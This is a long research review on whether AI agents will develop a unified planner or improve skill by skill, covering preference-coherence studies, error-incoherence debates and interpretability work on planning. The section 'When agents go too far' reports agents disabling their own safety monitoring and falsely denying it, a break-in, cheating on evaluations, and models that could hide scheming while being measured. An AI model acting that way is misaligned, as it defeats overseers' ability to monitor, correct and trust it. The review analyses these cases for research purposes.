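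Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence in every domain.

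Under the task-supply theory, automating AI research might not improve all of a model's skills at once. Automated researchers could make models faster, cheaper and better at tasks that a computer can check. But to improve a model's work in medicine or diplomacy, they might still need experience from hospitals or negotiations, which takes time to collect. The best reply is that better research could also find ways for models to learn from much less experience. The remaining disagreement is about whether automated researchers can improve how models generalize, or would mostly find better ways to train them on tasks that are easy to score.

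### How much belongs to the scaffold?

Some of the progress in agents may come from their scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) attributes much of the practical improvement in AI programming during 2025 to better scaffolds, namely Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The essay initially criticized METR for not testing them, but later added a correction because METR had tested both and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds.

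This suggests that improvements in the models themselves explain most of the growth in METR's horizons. But METR's confidence intervals are wide enough to hide a moderate difference between scaffolds, and its tasks are self-contained. A reader of the essay noted that scaffolds differ quite a lot on another programming benchmark, Terminal-Bench. A scaffold may matter more when an agent has to find its way around a large, unfamiliar project or keep notes over many sessions.

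Researchers can separate the two effects by testing old and new models in both old and new scaffolds. Suppose an old model completes 40% of tasks in an old scaffold and 45% in a new one, while a new model completes 50% and 70%. The new model alone adds 10 percentage points and the new scaffold alone adds 5, but together they add 30, so the other 15 points come from combining them.

Such combinations are likely because developers design them. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-5.3 as optimized for programming in Codex or similar environments. A user who got the new model and scaffold at the same time could mistake the combined gain for a planner emerging inside the model. Testing only the new pair couldn't rule out that mistake, so a jump in an agent's abilities is weak evidence for the threshold view unless the scaffold stays the same.

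### Findings that fit both views

Much of this evidence is compatible with a threshold that AI has yet to reach.

| Finding | Piecemeal explanation | Threshold explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rise and fall together | Tasks share skills, and developers improve many at once | Models have some shared ability, but haven't yet become general planners |
| Training transfers to some subjects and not others | Only some subjects reward the same strategies | A planner that could use the training everywhere hasn't formed |
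| AI is best at work that a program can check | Developers can supply more practice | Without a core, models depend on practice |
| Companies give AI more autonomy | Customers pay for results | Customers pay for results, with or without a core |

The findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that a core has already formed and improves every kind of thinking. Defenders of this idea could say that the core needs more knowledge of research before it can judge proposals well, but language models have already read a great deal of research. They could instead say that the core improves only planning and that judgment develops separately, but this would partly concede that abilities develop skill by skill.

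## What behaviour would show that agency is integrating?

A core that improved only planning might barely affect benchmark averages, but it should change an agent's behaviour in four ways that are visible from outside.

| Sign of integration | Why a planner should show it | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues the same goal by new means when something blocks the old ones | It compares actions by their results | Change the environment and check whether the actions still serve the goal |
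| Its plans combine skills that it never practiced together | It can use any skill whose effects it can predict | Test the skills separately, then in one job |
| Its preferences stay the same across contexts | One set of goals governs all its choices | Ask for many choices, in different wordings and settings |
| Its errors are systematic instead of random | A wrong goal or belief misleads it in the same way each time | Repeat a task and compare the failures |

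None of these four signs is enough alone to show that agency is integrating. A thermostat has one stable preference, and if its thermometer reads two degrees too high, it makes the same error every time. But it can't find another way to heat the room when the boiler fails. On the threshold view, all four signs should become much stronger together over a short stretch of progress, whereas on the piecemeal view they should strengthen gradually, and at different times in different kinds of work.

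### How well does a goal predict behavior?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at either the left or the right end. The mouse can see the cheese and walks toward it 80% of the time. Suppose we try to predict its moves by assuming only that it is after the cheese, with some level of competence. "Maximum entropy" means that the prediction is otherwise as random as possible. The best such prediction gives an 80% chance to the move toward the cheese. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that we gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus what a coin flip would have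 achieved:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always walks toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. The score also measures how much evidence each move provides. If a mouse walks toward the cheese 80% of the time, a typical record of ten moves favors the cheese explanation over random movement by about 7 to 1. If it always walks toward the cheese, the ratio is 1,024 to 1.

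A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behavior equally well. If we don't know a system's goal, we can use whichever candidate goal fits best. But Shah's objection to coherence arguments applies here, since with enough candidates, some goal will fit almost any consistent behavior.

A high score also doesn't show that the mouse plans. A mouse with the single habit of turning toward cheese would score 0.69 in this corridor. We could test for planning by adding a wall that the mouse can get around only by walking away from the cheese. A mouse with only the habit would push against the wall and its score would fall sharply, while a mouse that plans would still score high.

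*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies this kind of test to language models and adds tasks with several goals, some of which matter only as steps toward others. It also warns that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. For example, a mouse that can't find its way around the wall may behave much like one that doesn't want the cheese.

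### Using every skill for one job

Everitt and colleagues' ratio is meant to solve this problem by comparing an agent's score with the score its own skills would allow. They estimate the second score by testing each skill separately and then simulating the whole job. In the simplest job, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements. The simulation takes the errors the model made when it only had to measure a block, adds them to the blocks' true heights, and picks the two blocks that then look tallest. If the model uses its measuring skill fully, its real towers should be about as tall on average as the simulated ones.

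The hardest task comes closest to testing whether a model can combine skills. The model has to measure the blocks, work out how to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height, and build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and a random Wikipedia passage has a 20% chance of interrupting the feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to take their own measurements. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little.

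Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence. A model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, and it could then rebuild or give up. The models' ratios were fairly consistent across the four main tasks, and fairly consistent with other measures like this one. That suggests goal-directedness is a trait of the whole model, as the threshold view requires, and not a separate habit for each task. But every task involved stacking blocks, so the finding may not extend to other work. Everitt and colleagues also note that models sometimes get stuck repeating an action, and counting attempts alone can't distinguish this from determination.

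Showing that a model never practiced two skills together is even harder, because its training data covers so much. Invented tasks, such as Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles, help with this. A better test of the threshold view would track Everitt and colleagues' ratio across successive models and unrelated tasks. If the ratio jumped on every task while the separate skills improved only slightly, the jump would be hard to explain without integration.

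### Do models have consistent preferences?

If one set of goals came to govern a model's choices, its preferences should stop contradicting one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then showed each model many pairs of outcomes, in both orders, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred.

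Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each outcome. They assumed that a model's utility for outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μₓ, with variance σₓ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If a model's choices follow no consistent order, no set of utilities will predict them well.

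The fit improved steadily as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model answering at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. In answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o and its smaller version each kept similar rankings across seven languages and after a long programming task.

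Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But this result depends on whether the model can say it has no preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o that option when asking it to compare lives in 11 countries, and it took the option every time. When they removed the option, its choices again implied that it valued lives unequally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports similar behaviour in 24 models. When they could say that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances, they did so in 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

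This is a serious problem for claims about coherence, because a forced choice imposes completeness, the axiom that Thornley doubts. A model with a preferential gap has to pick an option anyway, and the fitted utilities then represent the gap as a weak preference or as indifference. Still, the forced answers aren't arbitrary, or they would contain many more cycles. A neutral option could also mislead by hiding a preference, since GPT-4o may have learned that the acceptable answer is to value all lives equally.

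Another worry is that models often favor whichever option comes first or second. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested this by swapping the order of the options. When one option was plainly better, position decided none of 1,260 choices. It decided 14% when each option had some advantage and 42% when the two were equally good. Position therefore works mostly as a tiebreaker, and Mazeika and colleagues' method of averaging over both orders should largely correct for this bias.

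A model can also rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments about a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Because these judgments were about someone else's preferences, they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

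It matters more whether a model's preferences affect what it does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. The models tended to prefer some tasks over others, such as explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But choosing an enjoyable task is very different from working toward an outcome.

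Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested that directly. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and the utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome was at stake.

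| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did better work when a prompt asked for it, but their work was not detectably better when it could bring about an outcome they preferred. Their training may have taught them to do their best whoever benefits, which would hide any motive to pursue those outcomes. But they did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so consequences had some effect on their work.

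As AI models have grown, their preferences have become more consistent, mostly gradually, but have not come to determine their behavior. In a general planner, the utilities fitted to its answers should also predict how hard it works and how it responds to obstacles.

### Systematic errors or a hot mess?

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that AI is heading toward such a planner. He proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently. Humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves.

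To test this, he recruited 14 colleagues and friends with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some listed 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another ranked them by how well a single, consistent set of goals would explain their behavior. In every category, the entities that seemed smarter to the first group seemed less coherent to the second.

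These ratings are opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the study a pilot. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of plans. A crow, for example, might look less coherent than a sea anemone because it does more. A less coherent system can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the share applied coherently. If the total rises from 100 to 300 while the share falls from 50% to 30%, effective capability rises from 50 to 90.

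Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein worked on, replaced opinions with measurements of models' errors. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far an agent's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Suppose an agent's code passes a test in 27 of 30 runs, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 0.1. The average result is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of the target, so bias² is 0.01. The other 0.09 is variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 90% here. Error-incoherence would be zero if the code failed every time.

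Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. The results depended on what they varied.

| What changed | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose in every setting |
| Longer reasoning than usual on the same question | Rose sharply, with similar accuracy |
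| Larger model, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger model, hardest questions | Stayed the same or rose, with a noisy trend |
| Developer's setting for more reasoning | Fell slightly for most models |
| Averaging several answers | Fell, because variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers |

They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. If agents develop in the same way, they should pursue roughly the right goal unreliably before they pursue any goal reliably. But these networks were trained to copy a hand-written search procedure, so they are weak evidence about a planner that forms by itself.

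Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence". The LessWrong user RobertM, in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. An extremely capable model that hardly ever erred could count as very incoherent, and this wouldn't make it safe. In the coding example, error-incoherence with a single test equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves from 50% to 90% also becomes more "incoherent". RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were as incoherent as smaller models' errors or less so.

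The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, but it may reflect the questions rather than the models. Because harder questions take more reasoning and cause more mistakes, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* replies that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, which would produce the same result with any model. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that Hägele and colleagues' measure mixes failures with different causes, which would need different fixes.

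Hägele and colleagues accepted some of this. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that parts of their blog post overstated what the results imply for alignment. Their revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But they still think more capable models won't automatically make more systematic errors. In their reply to RobertM, they note that developers work hard to reduce errors overall, but put no meaningful pressure on whether the remaining errors are systematic.

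One commenter gave a good reason to think the measure is still relevant. A capable planner with the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Errors that differ from run to run are therefore some evidence against such a planner. RobertM answered that a scheming model could look friendly and merely error-prone while researchers were measuring it. Hägele and colleagues' method would classify its scheming as bias only in tests where it acted on its real goal.

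Sohl-Dickstein made the prediction in this work that is most useful for the threshold view: if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should worry about AI that single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal. The models in the 2026 study, which date from the summer of 2025 or earlier, did not show the two rising together on hard tasks. Today's agents work reliably for far longer, so their errors could look different.

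### When agents go too far

Agents doing real work also face obstacles that no experimenter designed. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. OpenAI described two more a few days later. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

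At least three explanations are possible. The agents may have had a stable goal of their own, such as avoiding oversight. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so training may have taught them to finish whatever job they had and get past anything in the way. Or they may have misunderstood what their instructions allowed. A single incident can look the same in all three cases, but the explanations predict different behaviour if researchers rerun the job with changes.

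| Change to the job | Stable goal of its own | Trained persistence | Misread instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the limit explicitly | The agent looks for other ways to reach its goal, perhaps less openly | It breaks the limit less often, mostly when it is stuck | It respects the limit |
| Cancel the job halfway | It keeps pursuing its own goal | It stops, or carries on for a while out of habit | It stops |
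| Assign an unrelated job | It pursues the same unrequested outcome | It pursues the new job just as stubbornly | It shows no consistent pattern |

Persistence learned in training seems the most likely explanation for most cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. This explanation doesn't require a hidden goal, and it fits both the Hugging Face break-in and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests, because in both cases the models were trying to succeed at tasks people had given them. Misunderstanding probably contributed to the two monitoring cases, because the agents interpreted real instructions too broadly.

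The false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. An agent protecting its own goal would have a reason to lie, but so would one whose training had rewarded reports that made its work look successful. A language model can also give a wrong account of its actions without any aim. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether such denials become more common when the truth would put the agent at a disadvantage.

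Persistence of this kind is a partial sign of integration even if the agent has no stable goal, because the agent has to keep pursuing one outcome while it changes its methods. Such persistence can also do harm without a stable goal. But we can't tell from the published cases whether it appeared suddenly. Companies now give agents longer jobs and more access than they did a year ago, so the number of incidents would have risen even if the agents' behavior had stayed the same.

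## Can a general planner be seen forming inside a network?

Researchers also look inside the network because a planner and a large set of habits can produce the same actions. They have found plans in small game-playing networks and, on a much smaller scale, in language models.

### Telling a plan from a reflex

A planner represents something about the future, such as where a box should end up, and this representation influences what it does now, whereas a reflex leads straight from the present situation to an action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning: the system has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them guide its actions.

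Researchers looking for a plan usually start by training a probe, a very simple model that predicts a network's later actions from its current internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about those actions, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many steps ahead, though the task requires no planning.

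Researchers therefore also change the network's activity. If they replace its representation of one future with that of another, and its present choice changes to match, the representation is helping to cause the choice.

### A chess network that looks ahead

Strong chess programs usually combine a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero without its search program, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The paper used 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve but a weaker version couldn't.

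In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If a network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, it should have stored something important about h4. Jenner and colleagues could test this because Leela keeps separate numbers for each square. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied its numbers for one square into its run on the real position, and checked whether its output still favored the right move.

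When they did this for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example), the average effect was equivalent to cutting the chance of the right move from 50% to 13%. They then excluded that square, the square of the first move and the square they had altered. The most influential of the remaining 61 squares had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. They blocked this route by zeroing one of about 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the network's odds of choosing the correct move by enough to turn a 50% chance into 18% or less. A probe identified the later move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

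Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead, and they followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves, though its look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 study of the same mechanism, repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributed these failures to learned priors that override look-ahead. So a network can contain a planning mechanism that doesn't always control what the network does.

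The mechanism is closely tied to chess. Dozens of its components each follow the moves of one type of piece, including 22 for knights, and blocking the relevant ones often made the network miss the right move. The network's training was also unusual, because developers trained it to imitate the results of an earlier version that used a search program. This fits the suggestion by Hubinger and colleagues that a network might learn to plan by predicting planners.

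### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game through reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a search program. For each square, their probes predicted which way the agent would next move onto it and which way the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

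As the agent processed a level, it extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, its plan became more accurate.

To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then changed its internal activity to represent the long route, and compared the effects with those of random changes of similar size.

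| Layer changed | Agent walked the long way | After a random change | Agent pushed a box the long way | After a random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent and could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before making an irreversible move, and its plan changed 60% faster while it circled. They found little evidence that it compared several plans and chose the best one, but had low confidence in this negative result.

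In a later analysis of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how it plans and found something closer to a choice between plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and it stores routes in 59 of them. Connections between the channels extend each route a square at a time. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it, and when two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the information stored in the 59 route channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with only 10.5% for the other 37.

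The researchers conclude that this agent is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that does its own searching. The agent's internal values also differ slightly from the reward it trained on. Training penalized each step slightly, but the agent's stored routes don't represent length. It usually takes the shorter route because that one connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one.

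This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a planner that nobody designed. When the connections that extend routes were strengthened by a factor of 1.4, the planner solved a level on a 40-by-40 board after training on 10-by-10 boards. But its plans consist of directions on a grid, so it cannot represent a plan for migrating a database. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent trained on a version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

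### Choosing a word before writing toward it

Language models cover a much broader range of subjects, but the plans researchers have found inside them are much simpler. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line is about grabbing a carrot. Before the model started the second line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can match to a concept. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

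They also inserted features for unrelated words, such as "green", in 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, usually by writing a sentence that led up to it. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

Hanna and Ameisen treat this double effect as the test of planning. A representation must cause a later word and also make the model write something earlier that prepares for that word. They tested this on the choice between "a" and "an" in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an".

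The study compared five versions of the open model Qwen-3, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The smallest always chose "a". Among the medium-sized models, the larger ones were better at choosing "an", and the largest model of all was right on more than 80% of the sentences that needed it. Switching off the features for the planned word made the models do worse on these sentences. When the medium-sized models failed, boosting weakly active features for the planned word often corrected them, so these models already had part of the mechanism.

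The Qwen models planned much less when writing couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it mostly didn't look back for the sound it needed until near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen could make it switch to a different rhyme about 40% of the time, but the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better.

*What's the plan?* (2026) finds circuits in open models like those in Haiku and points to another possible case of planning. When a prompt steers a model toward a wrong answer, the model often writes reasoning that justifies it, so it must have been considering that answer before it wrote the reasoning.

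### A sudden change that didn't improve rhyming

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied rhyming couplets in 14 open models from three families. Probes at the line break detected the coming rhyme better in larger models. In the Gemma-3 family, the probe did better at the line break than at the next position by 11 percentage points in the model with 1 billion weights and by 38 in the model with 27 billion.

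They then tested whether the models used this information. They copied a model's internal activity at the line break after a first line ending in a word such as "fear" into a run where the line ended in "fright". In the Gemma-3 model with 27 billion weights, this changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time, depending on the layer. It had no effect in the versions with 4 and 12 billion weights and hardly any in the other families, even in a Llama-3 model with 70 billion. Those models relied instead on the last word of the first line.

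The threshold view predicts this kind of change inside a network, because the information was present in smaller models but only the largest Gemma-3 model relied on it. But relying on it doesn't seem to have made Gemma better at rhyming. When Ma and Rui changed the activity at the rhyme word itself, across all layers, the 12-billion-weight version switched to the new rhyme 90% of the time and the 27-billion-weight version 85% of the time, so both could evidently find a rhyme.

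The change may also have been less sudden than it looks, since the study included no model between 12 and 27 billion weights and its main tests used only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to a small, specialized mechanism of five attention heads, which move information between words. They say tests on prose, code and reasoning would be needed to show whether this mechanism is a general part of planning or just a way to handle rhymes.

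### How to test for a shared planner

To show that separate skills have integrated, researchers would have to find one mechanism that many kinds of planning depend on. They could locate the mechanism a model uses to plan a database migration, switch it off, and measure how well the model still plans a proof, a negotiation or a trip. They would also need to test tasks that don't require planning, because switching off something basic, such as the ability to copy a name from earlier in a text, would make the model worse at almost everything.

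| What gets worse when the mechanism is off | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only migrations and similar work | The model plans different kinds of work separately |
| Many unrelated tasks that require planning, but not equally difficult tasks that don't | The tasks share a planner |
| Nearly everything | The mechanism does something more basic than planning |

A stronger test would replace the goal instead of removing the mechanism. If a model had one planner for all kinds of tasks, researchers should be able to insert a different goal by the same method in each kind, and the model's plans should change to fit that goal.

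In similar work on concepts, Anthropic researchers found that Claude uses many of the same features to work out the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could change the answer in all three languages by inserting features taken from an English prompt. Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Networks can therefore come to use the same machinery in different settings, but a shared concept of size is still far from a shared method of planning.

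Hanna and Ameisen come closest to testing for a shared planner. They found that their models used different mechanisms for choosing articles and for completing couplets, and concluded that models have "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of a unified mechanism. Both mechanisms start with a representation of something the model will write later, but that similarity doesn't show that they share components. Hanna and Ameisen's explanation is that a model first learns to plan where planning is common and most improves its predictions. A small model may not have room to learn every kind of planning.

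These results support the piecemeal view, but only for models with up to 14 billion weights and plans that mostly reach a few words ahead. The main experiments switched off features for a task and measured the effect on that same task, so they can't rule out some overlap with the features used in other kinds of planning. Leading agents are much larger and keep many of their plans in written notes. If they have a shared planner, it might be a mechanism for writing and following those notes, and a test for a planned word inside the network would miss it. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unresolved whether modern AI agents optimize a goal internally.

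Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on models to plan than pretraining does, but they didn't test this. In pretraining, a model that fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a" still gets the correct "an" from the text before it has to predict the next word, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake. The Sokoban agents show that reinforcement learning can create a planner for one game. Researchers could test whether it also creates a shared planner in a language model by repeating the switching-off test on versions of the same model saved throughout reinforcement learning. The harm to unrelated tasks should rise sharply at some point if the threshold view is right, and stay small or grow slowly if the piecemeal view is right.

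### What grokking implies for early warning

In the grokking experiment on remainder sums, Nanda and colleagues examined saved versions of the network and found a general method forming before it affected performance. They divided the training into three phases.

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Performance on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training examples | Poor |
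| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method forms | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Training removes the memorized answers | Improves suddenly |

The researchers could see the middle phase because they knew that the finished network's rotations used five particular frequencies. They removed those frequencies from the outputs of earlier versions and measured how much worse each version did on its training examples. At first, removing them made little difference, because the network relied on memorized answers. During the middle phase, removing them did more and more harm, so the network was already switching to the general method while its scores stayed the same. Researchers call a measurement like this a progress measure.

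The networks switched methods because training also penalized large weights. The general method needs smaller weights than the memorized answers, so the penalty gradually favored it. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks didn't grok. With enough training data, networks learned to handle unseen sums without the long delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work, describes a theory in which the two mechanisms compete. The theory correctly predicted that a network could also return to memorizing.

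If a general planner formed in the same way, developers could detect it well before the agent's abilities jumped. In the remainder-sum network, a good progress measure would have given a warning thousands of passes in advance. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive these measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions, and nobody has a finished general planner to study. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come, and they needed a lot of manual work to understand a single-layer network.

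Planning may also show in an agent's behavior as it forms. Bush and colleagues examined versions of their Sokoban agent saved every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. The agent's internal plans became clearer at about the same time that it began to benefit from extra time to think. In this case, a simple test of behavior would have given roughly as much warning as looking inside the network.

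A more practical approach would be to find the planning mechanisms in a finished model and look for them in its successor during training. This could work if the mechanisms are similar across models. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main features in four other networks trained on Sokoban, but Ma and Rui found that Gemma's way of handling rhymes was missing from two other model families. Measures based on earlier models would best detect the same kind of planning, and could miss a planner that worked in a new way.
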